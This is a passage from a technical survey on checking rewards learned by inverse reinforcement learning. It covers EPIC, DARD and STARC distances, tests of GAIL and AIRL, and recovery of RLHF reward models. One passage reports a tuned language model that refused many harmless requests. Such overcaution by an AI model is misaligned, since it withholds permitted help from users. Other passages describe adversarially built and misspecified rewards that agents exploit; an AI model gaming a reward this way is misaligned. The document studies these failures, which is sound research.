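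The rollout method also needs somebody to judge the behaviour, and in medicine or on public roads it may be too dangerous to run an untested policy. Off-policy evaluation avoids this danger by estimating a policy's performance from old recordings. But it still evaluates a policy, so it can't separate a faulty reward from faulty training either. When the rollout method succeeds, it shows that one reward and one training algorithm produce acceptable behaviour in one environment.

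### Measuring the distance to a known reward

Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a measure that compares two rewards directly, without training anything. It removes the effects of shaping and rescaling before comparing the rewards.

It begins by converting each reward to a *canonical form*:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s when both the action and the destination are random, and m̄ is the average of m over all states. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by 100, it also lowers m(s) by 100, so subtracting m(s) cancels the change. The γm(s′) term cancels the change shaping makes for the state the agent enters, and the last term removes any constant.

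EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*, and turns it into a Pearson distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the canonical rewards are the same up to scale, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. It is a pseudometric. Unlike a metric, it can be 0 for two rewards whose numbers differ, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains.

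In the three-state world, γ = 1 and the true reward is +1 for returning to S from A and −1 for returning from B. The shaping potential is 0 at S, 1 at A and −1 at B. EPIC needs a reward for every pair of states, including moves the agent can't make, such as going straight from A to B.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | 0 | +1 | +⅓ |
| S to B | 0 | −1 | −⅓ |
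| A to S | +1 | 0 | +⅔ |
| B to S | −1 | 0 | −⅔ |
| A to B (impossible) | 0 | −2 | −⅔ |
| B to A (impossible) | 0 | +2 | +⅔ |

Staying in place earns 0 in every column. Under the true reward, leaving A earns 1, 0 or 0 depending on the destination, so m(A) is ⅓, while m(S) and m̄ are 0. The canonical reward for going from A to S is therefore 1 + 0 − ⅓ = ⅔. Under the shaped reward, m(A) is −⅔, and the same step gives 0 + 0 + ⅔ = ⅔. The two canonical forms agree on every step, so the distance is 0.

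Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a maze in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They measured each learned reward's distance from the true one using transitions from random behaviour, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two. Then they trained new agents on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and recorded the true return:

| Reward | Distance, random data | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixed data | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
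|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on true rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons of trajectories | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

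Among the five rewards above the last row, those with a small distance also had a good return, even after the wall had moved. The version of AIRL that uses actions did especially badly. Its distance of 0.776 means that its canonical reward had a slight negative correlation, about −0.2, with that of the true reward.

Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward to defeat EPIC. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. The expert rarely goes there, so the EPIC distance on expert data was 0.00005, lower than for any learned reward in the table. Yet agents trained on it did about as badly as those trained on AIRL's rewards. The problem showed up only on the mixed data, whose trajectories both got around the wall and wandered off the path. Gleave and colleagues conclude that any black-box test, including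 the rollout method, has predictive power only for the transitions it covers. This is a serious limit for IRL, because the most readily available data come from the expert.

EPIC comes with a guarantee as well. *Regret* is the true return lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one, and Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward and K measures how badly the coverage distribution under-represents the transitions that the optimal policies make. The bound is very loose. With 16 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 1,024. If γ is 0.99 and the reward has size 1, the distance must then be below about 0.0000006 before the bound rules out losing a whole point. The practical case for EPIC rests on experiments like the maze.

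### Rewards for impossible moves

EPIC's canonical form averages over random destinations, which includes many impossible moves. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. Including these moves is harmless when the reward is written by hand, but a network learns only from moves that do happen, so its outputs for impossible ones are unreliable.

Suppose a network learns the shaped reward in the three-state world exactly on the four possible steps, but outputs 0 instead of −2 and +2 on the two impossible ones. No agent in that world could detect the difference. Yet the two wrong outputs change m(A) and m(B), which raises the EPIC distance to the true reward, measured over the four possible steps, from 0 to 0.53.

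Wulfe and colleagues' Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) draws the destinations from a model of the dynamics, so it evaluates the network mostly on moves that could occur. In the example, this brings the distance back to 0. But the difference that EPIC detects would matter if someone built a road from A to B, because the loop from S through A and B would then earn +1 under the learned reward and −1 under the true one. EPIC guards against any change in the dynamics, while DARD assumes that they will stay roughly the same.

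EPIC and DARD distances differed widely for learned rewards. In the bouncing-balls task, a network trained by regression to copy a shaped reward had an EPIC distance of 0.69 from the true reward, almost as far as an unrelated reward, although agents trained on it performed as well as those trained on the shaped reward itself. Its DARD distance was 0.028. In a task with a simulated robot arm, a reward learned from comparisons had a slightly smaller EPIC distance than one learned by regression (0.165 against 0.182), but agents trained on them scored 32.8 and 82.3 respectively. The DARD distances, 0.064 and 0.050, were in the right order, but the gap was narrow for such different results. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when all nearby transitions have nearly the same reward, as when a robot moves in tiny steps toward a goal, because noise in the network then obscures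 the real differences.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, found further faults in both measures. Both can treat two rewards as different even when they give every action the same expected reward. For example, +10 for a dry road and −10 for an equally likely icy one would count as different from 0 for both. DARD can also still be affected by rewards for impossible moves. Skalse and colleagues show this with three states that follow a fixed cycle whatever the action. They construct two rewards that are both 0 on every possible move, but DARD gives them a positive distance because they differ on impossible ones.

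Their alternative is a family of measures called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). One member uses the canonical form

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random, and the average runs over the next states S′ that the action can actually lead to. Averaging merges the dry and icy outcomes, and V absorbs the shaping. The method then divides each canonical reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results.

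Skalse and colleagues prove a guarantee in both directions. Take any switch from one policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly. The true return lost satisfies

loss ≤ U · (best possible true return − worst possible true return) · d,

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant for the environment. There is also always some such switch that loses at least a fixed fraction of the same quantity. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. EPIC's bound uses the size of the reward in place of the range of returns, which can be misleading. In the three-state world with a potential of 100 at A, individual rewards reach +100, while a loop through A and a loop through B differ by only 2 points. The STARC theorems don't show that U is small, however, so they don't turn a particular distance into a useful limit on the loss.

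On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC measure built in the same way. A different norm raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. This advantage is moderate, and it comes from environments small enough for exact calculation. In a simulated robot arm with continuous positions, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. They estimated a distance of 0.90, on a scale that ends at 2, between two equivalent rewards whose true distance was 0. The estimates still ranked four rewards in the expected order, but nobody could have told from a distance of 0.90 that two rewards were equivalent.

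All three measures compare one reward with another, so they are mainly useful for testing a learning method on a task where the true reward is known. For tasks where it isn't, Gleave and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's creators could build a good proxy reward once, from a large amount of human data, and compare new rewards with that. If the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and a new reward is within 0.10 of the proxy, the new one must be within 0.15 of the true reward. But somebody still has to establish that the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward.

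The other suggestion is to learn many rewards with different methods or data and look for clusters, because a result reached by several routes is more likely to be right. Agreement is evidence against random training errors, but not against an ambiguity that all the methods share. In the three-state world, ten learners could all return the same shaped reward and fail when the actions swap effects.

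### Asking the demonstrator

People who can't write a reward down can still answer questions about it. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) ask how few questions can establish that an agent shares a person's values, and compare the result to a driving test. They study people with explicit reward functions and people whose values are only implicit. They prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify an agent across an infinite set of environments.

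A linear reward can plausibly be verified without knowing the true one. Suppose a learned reward gives −1 per highway mile, −2 per local mile and −0.5 per left turn. We can ask the driver whether 1.9 highway miles are better than one local mile, and whether 2.1 highway miles are worse. If both answers are yes, the driver considers a local mile between 1.9 and 2.1 times as bad as a highway mile. Two similar questions bound the weight on left turns. If all four answers are yes, the weights are nearly right for any road map, provided that the driver cares only about these three features and answers accurately. A neural reward over camera images can't be checked this way because it has no short list of ratios to ask about.

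Mahmud and colleagues object that this kind of test can detect a bad reward but not repair it, and that it can check only situations that occur in training. The second objection seems too strong for a linear reward with a complete list of features, but it is reasonable when the features are incomplete or unknown. In their method, a tester judges explanations of the reward, so a familiar scene can reveal a mistake the reward makes about an unfamiliar one.

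In the workshop paper, they also work out how quickly such judgements narrow down a linear reward. Each choice between two randomly generated explanations rules out half of the remaining candidates on average, so removing a fraction p of them takes

k = log₂(1/(1 − p))

choices. Seven choices remove about 99%. The figure is less impressive than it looks, because the candidates fill a space with one dimension per feature. With the taxi model's 22 features, if the remaining range shrinks equally in every direction, removing 99% of the volume narrows each weight by only about a fifth. If the tester can state the exact gradient of the intended reward, a single answer is enough, but for a linear reward this means writing down the weights, which is what IRL was supposed to make unnecessary.

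Both approaches show that a reward matches the tester's answers to the questions asked. Concluding that it would match on other questions requires an assumption about the form of the reward, and this assumption is strongest for the simplest rewards. Both approaches also rely on the tester's judgement, which may be poor for the same reason that the tester couldn't write the reward down.

### Keeping several candidates

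Another response to the argument is to stop insisting on a single reward. Bayesian IRL gives each candidate a probability:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R)

P(R) is the probability before seeing the data D, and P(D | R) is the probability of the data if R were the true reward. Mahmud and colleagues use a version for ranked trajectories. The probability that someone prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂ is

exp(βR(τ₁)) / (exp(βR(τ₁)) + exp(βR(τ₂))),

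where R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward and β represents how reliable the rankings are. With β = 1 and a difference of 2 points, the better trajectory wins 88% of the time.

In their driving example, four candidate rewards all fit the data. The car may stop for pedestrians and ignore dogs, stop for pedestrians with dogs, stop for pedestrians or dogs (the intended rule), or stop for every object, including leaves and plastic bags. Suppose all four assign the same total reward to every recorded trajectory. Then P(D | R) is the same for all of them, so if each starts with a probability of 25%, each will still have 25% after a million recordings. The data can't resolve the ambiguity, but the method at least reports it, whereas a method that returns one network would pick one candidate and give no sign of the other three.

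A tester can also use the probabilities to choose which question to ask the driver. Two of the four candidates stop the car for a dog on its own and two don't, so a single answer removes half of them. Only one of the four stops for a plastic bag, so an answer about the bag might remove just that one. The tester can skip the many scenes where all the candidates agree.

The calculation is limited to the candidate rewards someone put in. If the driver also brakes for horses but no candidate includes horses, the probabilities will still add up to 100%, and nothing in them will reveal the omission. There are too many possible neural rewards to list, so researchers approximate the distribution by sampling. Mahmud and colleagues find that simple samplers become inefficient and use gradient-based methods for networks instead. Their verification procedure gives the tester the most probable reward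 and uses the others only if that one fails, so other rewards may be just as probable as one that passes every test.

### Language models with a known training objective

Language models allow a more direct check because developers often tune them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a *reward model* trained on people's preferences scores the language model's answers. A researcher can compare the reward inferred from the tuned model's answers with this reward model. In 2025, Joselowitz and colleagues applied IRL to language models to reconstruct the models' training goals.

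IR³, the method that Beigi and colleagues used to compare a language model before and after tuning, starts from a maximum-entropy model of what tuning does:

π_tuned(τ | x) = π_base(τ | x) · exp(R(x, τ)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is a prompt, τ is an answer, β controls how closely the tuned model stays to the original, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that became more common after tuning must have had a relatively high reward. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer, so the reward network instead learns to pick out the tuned model's answer from among four of the original's. It gives each answer a probability of being the tuned one:

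P(answer i) = exp R(x, τᵢ) / Σⱼ exp R(x, τⱼ)

Z(x) and the original model's probabilities cancel out of this formula. If the network scores the tuned answer 2 and the other four 0, the tuned answer gets a probability of 65%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Beigi and colleagues repeated this for five known reward models. The recovered rewards had high rank correlations with the known ones and agreed with them on 84 to 88% of pairs of answers. The top 10% of answers under each recovered reward and its known counterpart overlapped by 89 to 93%, which matters because training pushes a model toward those answers. The correlations may understate the agreement, because if they pool answers to different prompts, they count the harmless constant for each prompt as an error.

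They then trained the original model again, this time on the recovered reward, with the same algorithm and settings. The table compares this with two ways of copying the tuned model that produce no separate reward network: plain imitation of its answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer the tuned model's answers to the original's.

| Model | Score on the known reward | Win rate against the tuned model |
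|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Trained on the recovered reward | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Tuned model | 4.55 | 50.0% |

Training on the recovered reward reproduced about 94% of the improvement from tuning, which is good evidence that the reward captured what tuning had changed. But this check uses the rollout method again, with the same starting model and algorithm, so it doesn't test how the recovered reward would behave under different training.

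To make the suspicious features readable, Beigi and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise what the texts that most activated each one had in common. In a model that had become too cautious, they found 19 such features in three groups: stock refusals, hedging and deference, and phrases about safety. These labels could easily be plausible but wrong, so retraining the model with a penalty on the features was a more convincing test. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones stayed at about 90%, so the features were evidently related to the excessive caution.

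These experiments verify that the method can recover a training objective, but that objective may be flawed, since the known reward is a network trained on people's preferences. If that network scores long answers too highly, an accurate reconstruction will too. This is useful to an auditor looking for such flaws, though somebody still has to recognise them as flaws. When a model's training objective is secret, the auditor also has to assume that the method works as well on that model as it did on the five in these experiments.

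In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a reward with few enough weights for a person to read. They borrow a model of polite speech from cognitive science, in which a speaker weighs being informative, being kind, and appearing to strike a particular balance between the two. The language model reads about someone who baked a cake that deserves, for example, one star out of five, and chooses one of eight remarks, such as "not amazing". From many such choices, Murthy and colleagues compute a Bayesian distribution over the weights.

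Nobody knows a language model's true weights for kindness and honesty, so inferred weights cannot be compared with them. Murthy and colleagues instead instructed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to do both, and the inferred weights moved as expected. This check does not require knowing the true reward, and it would catch a method whose weights had nothing to do with the speaker's goals. It confirms the direction of a change but not the size of any weight. The fit to new data was also modest, with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights drawn at random.

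## How learned rewards turn out wrong

The remaining charge against neural rewards is that they are often wrong. What counts as wrong depends on what the reward is for, and researchers apply at least four standards:

| Standard | What a reward must do to meet it |
|---|---|
| Separation | Score the expert's behaviour above the learner's |
| Retraining | Train a fresh policy to the expert's level in the same environment |
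| Transfer | Train a fresh policy to the expert's level in a changed environment |
| Intent | Match what the demonstrator wanted |

A reward can meet one standard and fail the next. If an expert records her drives in the rain and the learner practises in sunshine, a reward for wet roads separates the two sets of recordings perfectly. But no choice of route changes the weather, so a new policy can't learn anything from that reward. The shaped reward from the three-state world trains a perfect policy until the two actions swap effects. If a driver avoids a tunnel only because she thinks it is still closed, a reward that penalises tunnels could produce routes as good as hers in any city, although she has nothing against tunnels.

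However, this order isn't strict. A reward of 1 at a distant goal may match exactly what the demonstrator wanted and still fail at retraining, because a new policy might never reach the goal by chance.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes two uses of IRL. For imitation, the inferred preferences only need to help reproduce the expert's behaviour. They must match the expert's real preferences when IRL is used for *preference elicitation*, which aims to find out what someone wants. Simulated experiments rarely test intent separately, because researchers usually train the expert on a reward they wrote themselves.

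### Retraining from scratch

Much of the evidence on retraining comes from *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by GRACE's first author. Sapora and colleagues ran a GAIL-style method on four simulated robots (Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid), with 100 expert trajectories for each. They kept the final discriminator as a reward and trained new policies on it from scratch in the same simulator. In Ant, the new policies earned a negative return. In the other three environments, the policies stopped improving at a mediocre level, and Sapora and colleagues suspect that more training wouldn't have helped.

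Older methods such as maximum-entropy IRL are less prone to this problem because they train a policy to completion after every change to the reward, which tests whether the new reward can train a policy. GAIL and AIRL take only small policy steps between reward updates, so they don't test whether the latest reward could train a policy that hadn't already been trained on all the earlier ones.

The failure develops in steps:

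1. Early in training, the learner's robot mostly falls over, and the discriminator learns to give falling a low score.
2. The learner improves and stops falling. Its latest recordings contain only clumsy walking, so the discriminator's updates now depend on how clumsy walking differs from the expert's gait.
3. Those updates change weights that also affect the score for falling. With no recordings of falls left in the training data, nothing corrects that score if it drifts.
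4. At the end, the discriminator can pick out small differences between good gaits, but its score for falling could be almost anything.
5. A fresh policy begins by falling over, so the first rewards it receives are the least reliable ones.

The third step is an example of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network trained on new examples can abruptly lose what it learned from old ones. In an appendix to the original AIRL paper, Fu and colleagues warned that an AIRL reward can "forget" the signal it gave to an earlier policy, which makes the final reward hard to optimise from scratch. To reduce the effect, they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one.

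Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, measured the forgetting directly. They trained GAIL on the running robot HalfCheetah and saved the discriminator every five iterations. They also trained a separate policy on the true reward, recorded its behaviour at every stage from poor to good, and scored all the recordings with every saved discriminator. The early discriminators classified poor running as non-expert, but the final ones no longer did and gave it a higher reward than good running.

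The final discriminator more likely failed on the poor recordings because of forgetting than because they were unfamiliar. The recordings came from a different training run, so the early discriminators had never seen them either, yet classified them well. For a fresh policy, a reward like this is worse than an uninformative one because it favours continued poor behaviour.

### Repairing the reward

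Sapora and colleagues tried several fixes. They trained the discriminator on a buffer of trajectories from all past policies. They also trained five learners and five discriminators in parallel, each discriminator on data from a different learner, and used the discriminators' average output as the reward. A single discriminator may give an unvisited state a far too high score, but five trained on different data are less likely to make the same mistake. Finally, they replaced the learner with an untrained policy at random moments, often at first and less often later, so that the data continued to include the mistakes of untrained policies.

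To compare the repairs, they measured the correlation between the recovered reward and the true one on states the learner visited:

| Version | One learner | Five learners |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Basic method with buffer | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Basic method with resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Basic method with larger reward network | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| All repairs | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| All repairs except resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |

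Most of the improvement came from the resets. With five learners, adding only the resets to the basic method achieved nearly as much as all the repairs together, and removing them from the full set undid most of the gain. This fits the forgetting explanation well, since a reset supplies the data that step 3 lacks. A larger reward network made the results worse, so a lack of capacity didn't cause the basic network's failure.

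Even the best version's reward had a correlation of only 0.67 with the true reward, so it accounts for a little under half of the variation. That figure may be too pessimistic, because harmless shaping can lower the correlation between raw rewards. The retrained policies are better evidence. Retraining worked much better with the repairs, but it was slow in Walker and Ant.

Slow retraining has a different cause. The method scores a reward by how much better the expert does than the learner, and potential shaping adds the same amount to both returns. Training therefore has no reason to prefer a reward that guides a beginner toward good behaviour over an equivalent one that doesn't. Sapora and colleagues added the guidance afterwards with an *evolution strategy*, a search method that needs no gradients:

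1. Start with a small network for the potential Φ and make 64 copies, each with random changes to its weights.
2. Train a fresh policy with each copy's shaping added to the recovered reward.
3. Score each copy by the area under its learning curve, which is larger when the policy improves sooner. The curve uses the recovered reward, because the method has no access to the true one.
4. Move the original network's weights toward the changes that scored best, and repeat for 300 generations.

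The new policies then matched or beat the expert in Hopper and Humanoid, and in Ant they scored thousands of points above the basic method. Sapora and colleagues tried using the expert's own value estimates as the potential. In theory this is the ideal choice, but it slowed learning in three of the four environments. They suspect that the estimates are accurate only in states the expert visits, which a policy rarely reaches early in training.

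The search requires 64 × 300 = 19,200 training runs, though for Hopper and Walker each run covered only the first fifth of training. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that on a real robot the search would take more training than it saves, and recommend it where a simulator that needs little compute is available. Since shaping can't change which policy is optimal, the search also can't correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour.

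### Changing the environment

Fu and colleagues tested whether AIRL's rewards survive a change in the environment. In one task, a point had to reach a goal by going around the left side of a wall, and at test time the only way past was on the right. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forward, and then the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. In both, they trained a new policy on the old reward:

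| Method | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL's old policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. A reward that could also depend on actions was about as useless as the old policy, because it rewarded the agent for following a path that was now blocked. With the state-only reward, the disabled ant learned a new way to move, turning to face forward and crawling on its hind legs, but it scored only 41% as much as an ant trained on the true reward. These differences support Fu and colleagues' argument for state-only rewards.

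The results are weaker evidence about neural rewards because the reward term g in these robot experiments was linear. Only the shaping term h was a neural network with hidden layers. A weighted sum of state variables can express a goal such as running forward if forward speed is one of the variables. The reward in AIRL's best-known transfer result is therefore closer to the Pittsburgh taxi model than to a deep reward network.

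Later tests of AIRL were less favourable. In the maze that Gleave and colleagues used to test EPIC, agents trained on its state-only reward did badly even before the wall moved. Luo and colleagues changed the gravity in four robot simulations and measured what they call *reward consistency*. They trained a policy on the learned reward and checked after each update whether the learned return and the true return had moved in the same direction. A consistency of 1 means that they always agreed:

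| Robot | Luo and colleagues' method | AIRL, state only | AIRL, state and action | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Walker | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Most of AIRL's figures are close to chance, and policies trained on its rewards failed to learn. However, the measure evaluates each reward using policies trained on it, and when a policy is barely changing, noise can determine whether its return rises or falls. A low figure may therefore partly result from the failure to learn, as well as help explain it.

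Luo and colleagues' method deals with forgetting by saving a discriminator every five iterations and averaging their rewards, since the early discriminators are accurate about beginners and the late ones about near-experts. To make the reward less dependent on the dynamics, the method also restricts the discriminator's input. Separate networks compress the state and the action, and a penalty removes information that would help predict the next state. Without that prediction, the discriminator can't compute a shaping term such as γΦ(s′) from the action. Under altered gravity, policies trained on the resulting reward did about as well as policies trained on the true reward.

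That penalty needs careful tuning. Without it, the learned reward could train HalfCheetah under normal gravity but not under altered gravity. Performance also fell when the penalty was too strong, probably because information about where an action leads is often also information about the task. Unlike state-only AIRL, this method lets the reward depend on actions, as it must for a robot that should save energy.

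Zhang and colleagues, in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend AIRL, arguing that its critics paired it with the wrong training algorithms. They compared proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's data, with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data and adds a bonus for randomness. AIRL imitated the expert better with SAC, but the resulting rewards transferred poorly. When they learned the reward with PPO and trained the new policy with SAC, the policy performed almost as well as one trained on the true reward in all five maze and ant tasks. Performance also stayed good with rewards saved at six points late in training, so the result didn't depend on a lucky choice of when to save the reward.

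These tests trained new policies from scratch, so they show that forgetting doesn't necessarily ruin an AIRL reward. They also complicate Luo and colleagues' comparison, which used PPO throughout. In Zhang and colleagues' harder tasks, the rewards learned with PPO did markedly better when SAC trained the new policy. But PPO can't fully explain Luo and colleagues' results, because their own rewards worked with it.

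It's less clear why SAC damages the reward. Zhang and colleagues derive an extra term in the reward that depends on the average of log π(a|s) under the expert's policy, and therefore on the old environment, but their derivation assumes an expert that gets no benefit from randomness. If such an expert has a single best action in each state, it takes that action with probability 1, and log 1 is 0, so the extra term disappears. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues instead emphasise the instability from training on data collected by older policies. The experiments are a better reason to avoid SAC at this stage than either explanation.

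Sapora and colleagues tried two changes of their own. In one, the simulator replaced 5% of the robot's actions with random ones, and in the other, it varied the robot's limb lengths and joint ranges. In both cases, retraining on the repaired and shaped reward worked better than directly copying the expert's actions. Changing the robot's body hurt direct copying more, and this is also where one would expect a reward to be most useful.

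### Cues that accompany the goal

A reward can pass all of these tests and still depend on the wrong thing. For example, the driving reward that depends on the dashboard brake light might give 1 for braking when the light is on and 1 for not braking when it is off. A car that never brakes would then earn 1 at every step, as the expert does, because its light never comes on.

Methods such as GAIL and AIRL have some protection against this mistake because they compare the expert with a learner that acts, and the learner's mistakes supply examples that the demonstrations lack. Once a learner drives into the car ahead with its brake light off, the light no longer separates good driving from bad, and the discriminator has to use something else, such as the distance to the car ahead.

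This protection fails when the cue and the goal always appear together in the training environment. If every dog in the simulator has an owner beside it, no learner can discover that the reward doesn't depend on dogs. The score display in Seaquest was a cue of this kind. Retraining in the same environment can't expose such a cue, and a transfer test exposes it only if the new environment happens to separate the cue from the goal. For example, Fu and colleagues moved the walls in their maze test. If the goal is always in the same corner, a reward for being in that corner passes this test as easily as a reward for reaching the goal. To tell the two rewards apart, someone has to suspect that the corner is the cue and move the goal.

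### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

To infer what people want from what they do, an IRL method needs a model of how wants lead to actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine the three most common ones. One assumes that the demonstrator always acts optimally. Another is maximum causal entropy. The third, called Boltzmann rationality, makes better actions exponentially more likely:

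P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ*(s, a))

Here Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. No person fits any of the models exactly, and researchers can detect differences between human demonstrations and data generated from these models. Skalse and Abate ask how far the demonstrator can depart from each model before the learned reward favours the wrong policy, even with unlimited data.

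A method that assumes an optimal demonstrator is not robust to any departure from optimality. The Boltzmann model is much more robust. It still finds a reward with the right optimal policy if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often, whatever the exact frequencies. For example, if a driver prefers the highway but takes it on only 55% of mornings, the learned reward still favors the highway. But if habit puts her on the slower road 60% of the time, the learned reward favors that road, even though she prefers the highway.

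Learning a reward that ranks all policies correctly is harder than learning one that only identifies the best policy. The only error that preserves the full ranking is a wrong value of β in the Boltzmann model, or a wrong weight on randomness in maximum causal entropy. Both errors only rescale the reward, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

All three models are also sensitive to errors in the discount factor and the dynamics. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, although they had supposed in the 2022 paper that it would. However small the error in the assumed discount factor, the distance between the learned reward and the true one can reach at least 0.5. They use a STARC distance on which 0 means that two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 means that they rank them in opposite ways.

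The cause is potential shaping. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor γ₁ when the real one is γ₂. Adding γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward makes no difference to how well it fits, so the demonstrations can't rule out any Φ. But

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is harmless under the real discount factor. The rest is a bonus for entering states where Φ is high. If γ₁ is 0.99, γ₂ is 0.98 and Φ is 1,000 at one car park and 0 elsewhere, the bonus is 10 for every step that ends in the car park. An agent that stays there forever collects 10/(1 − 0.98) = 500. This reward fits the demonstrations as well as one without the bonus, but an agent that optimises it may drive to the car park and stay there.

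An error in the dynamics has a similar effect, as in the icy road example. Errors in the observed policy can also lead to a wrong reward. Skalse and Abate prove that for any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward, two rewards with nearly opposite rankings can produce almost identical policies. This can happen when the demonstrator acts almost at random, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two-state example.

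These theorems describe the worst case. An algorithm that prefers small or sparse rewards would be unlikely to choose a potential of 1,000 for a car park. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the allowed rewards might avoid some failures, provided the true reward is within the limits. But IRL users often pick the discount factor more or less arbitrarily, and estimates of how strongly humans discount the future vary widely. A method also can't simply learn the demonstrator's errors along with the reward. A driver who always takes the slow road may like slow roads, or may want to get home quickly and choose badly, and the recordings are the same either way. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations doesn't resolve this ambiguity.

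### Demonstrators who don't know the best route

Demonstrators sometimes choose badly because they don't know about a better option, and the learned reward can mistake their ignorance for a preference. Suppose 20 drivers each know a different shortcut and drive past the other 19, so that 95% of drivers pass any given shortcut without taking it. A maximum-entropy model with a single choice explains this with a reward gap of log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 against the shortcut. The data include a driver taking each shortcut, but the method treats those choices as noise.

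Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) built almost exactly this case in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Their world is a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, and each demonstrator knows how to use only one. They measured how far the best behaviour under the learned reward falls short of optimal as the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20. With maximum-entropy IRL, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

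Their own method takes a limit for each demonstrator on how far that person's return falls below the best possible one, and rules out every reward under which anyone exceeds their limit. It doesn't assume that frequent behaviour is good. If a reward makes one driver's shortcut a large enough mistake to exceed that driver's limit, the method excludes it even if 19 others never took the shortcut. Among the remaining rewards, it picks one under which the demonstrators outperform a poor baseline policy by as much as possible. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20.

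Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a small language model that had to solve arithmetic problems by calling five tools. Each of the five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. On average, the score learned by maximum-entropy IRL ranked a perfect answer above one with at most one mistake in 32% of comparisons, which is worse than a constant score would do. The score learned by the new method did so in 70%.

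Kim and colleagues chose both tasks so that most of the data would be wrong in any given situation, which is the worst case for fitting frequencies. Their method also needs a limit on how bad each demonstrator can be, and setting that limit too low may rule out the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the limits when they are unknown, and they leave a more principled way of choosing them to future work.

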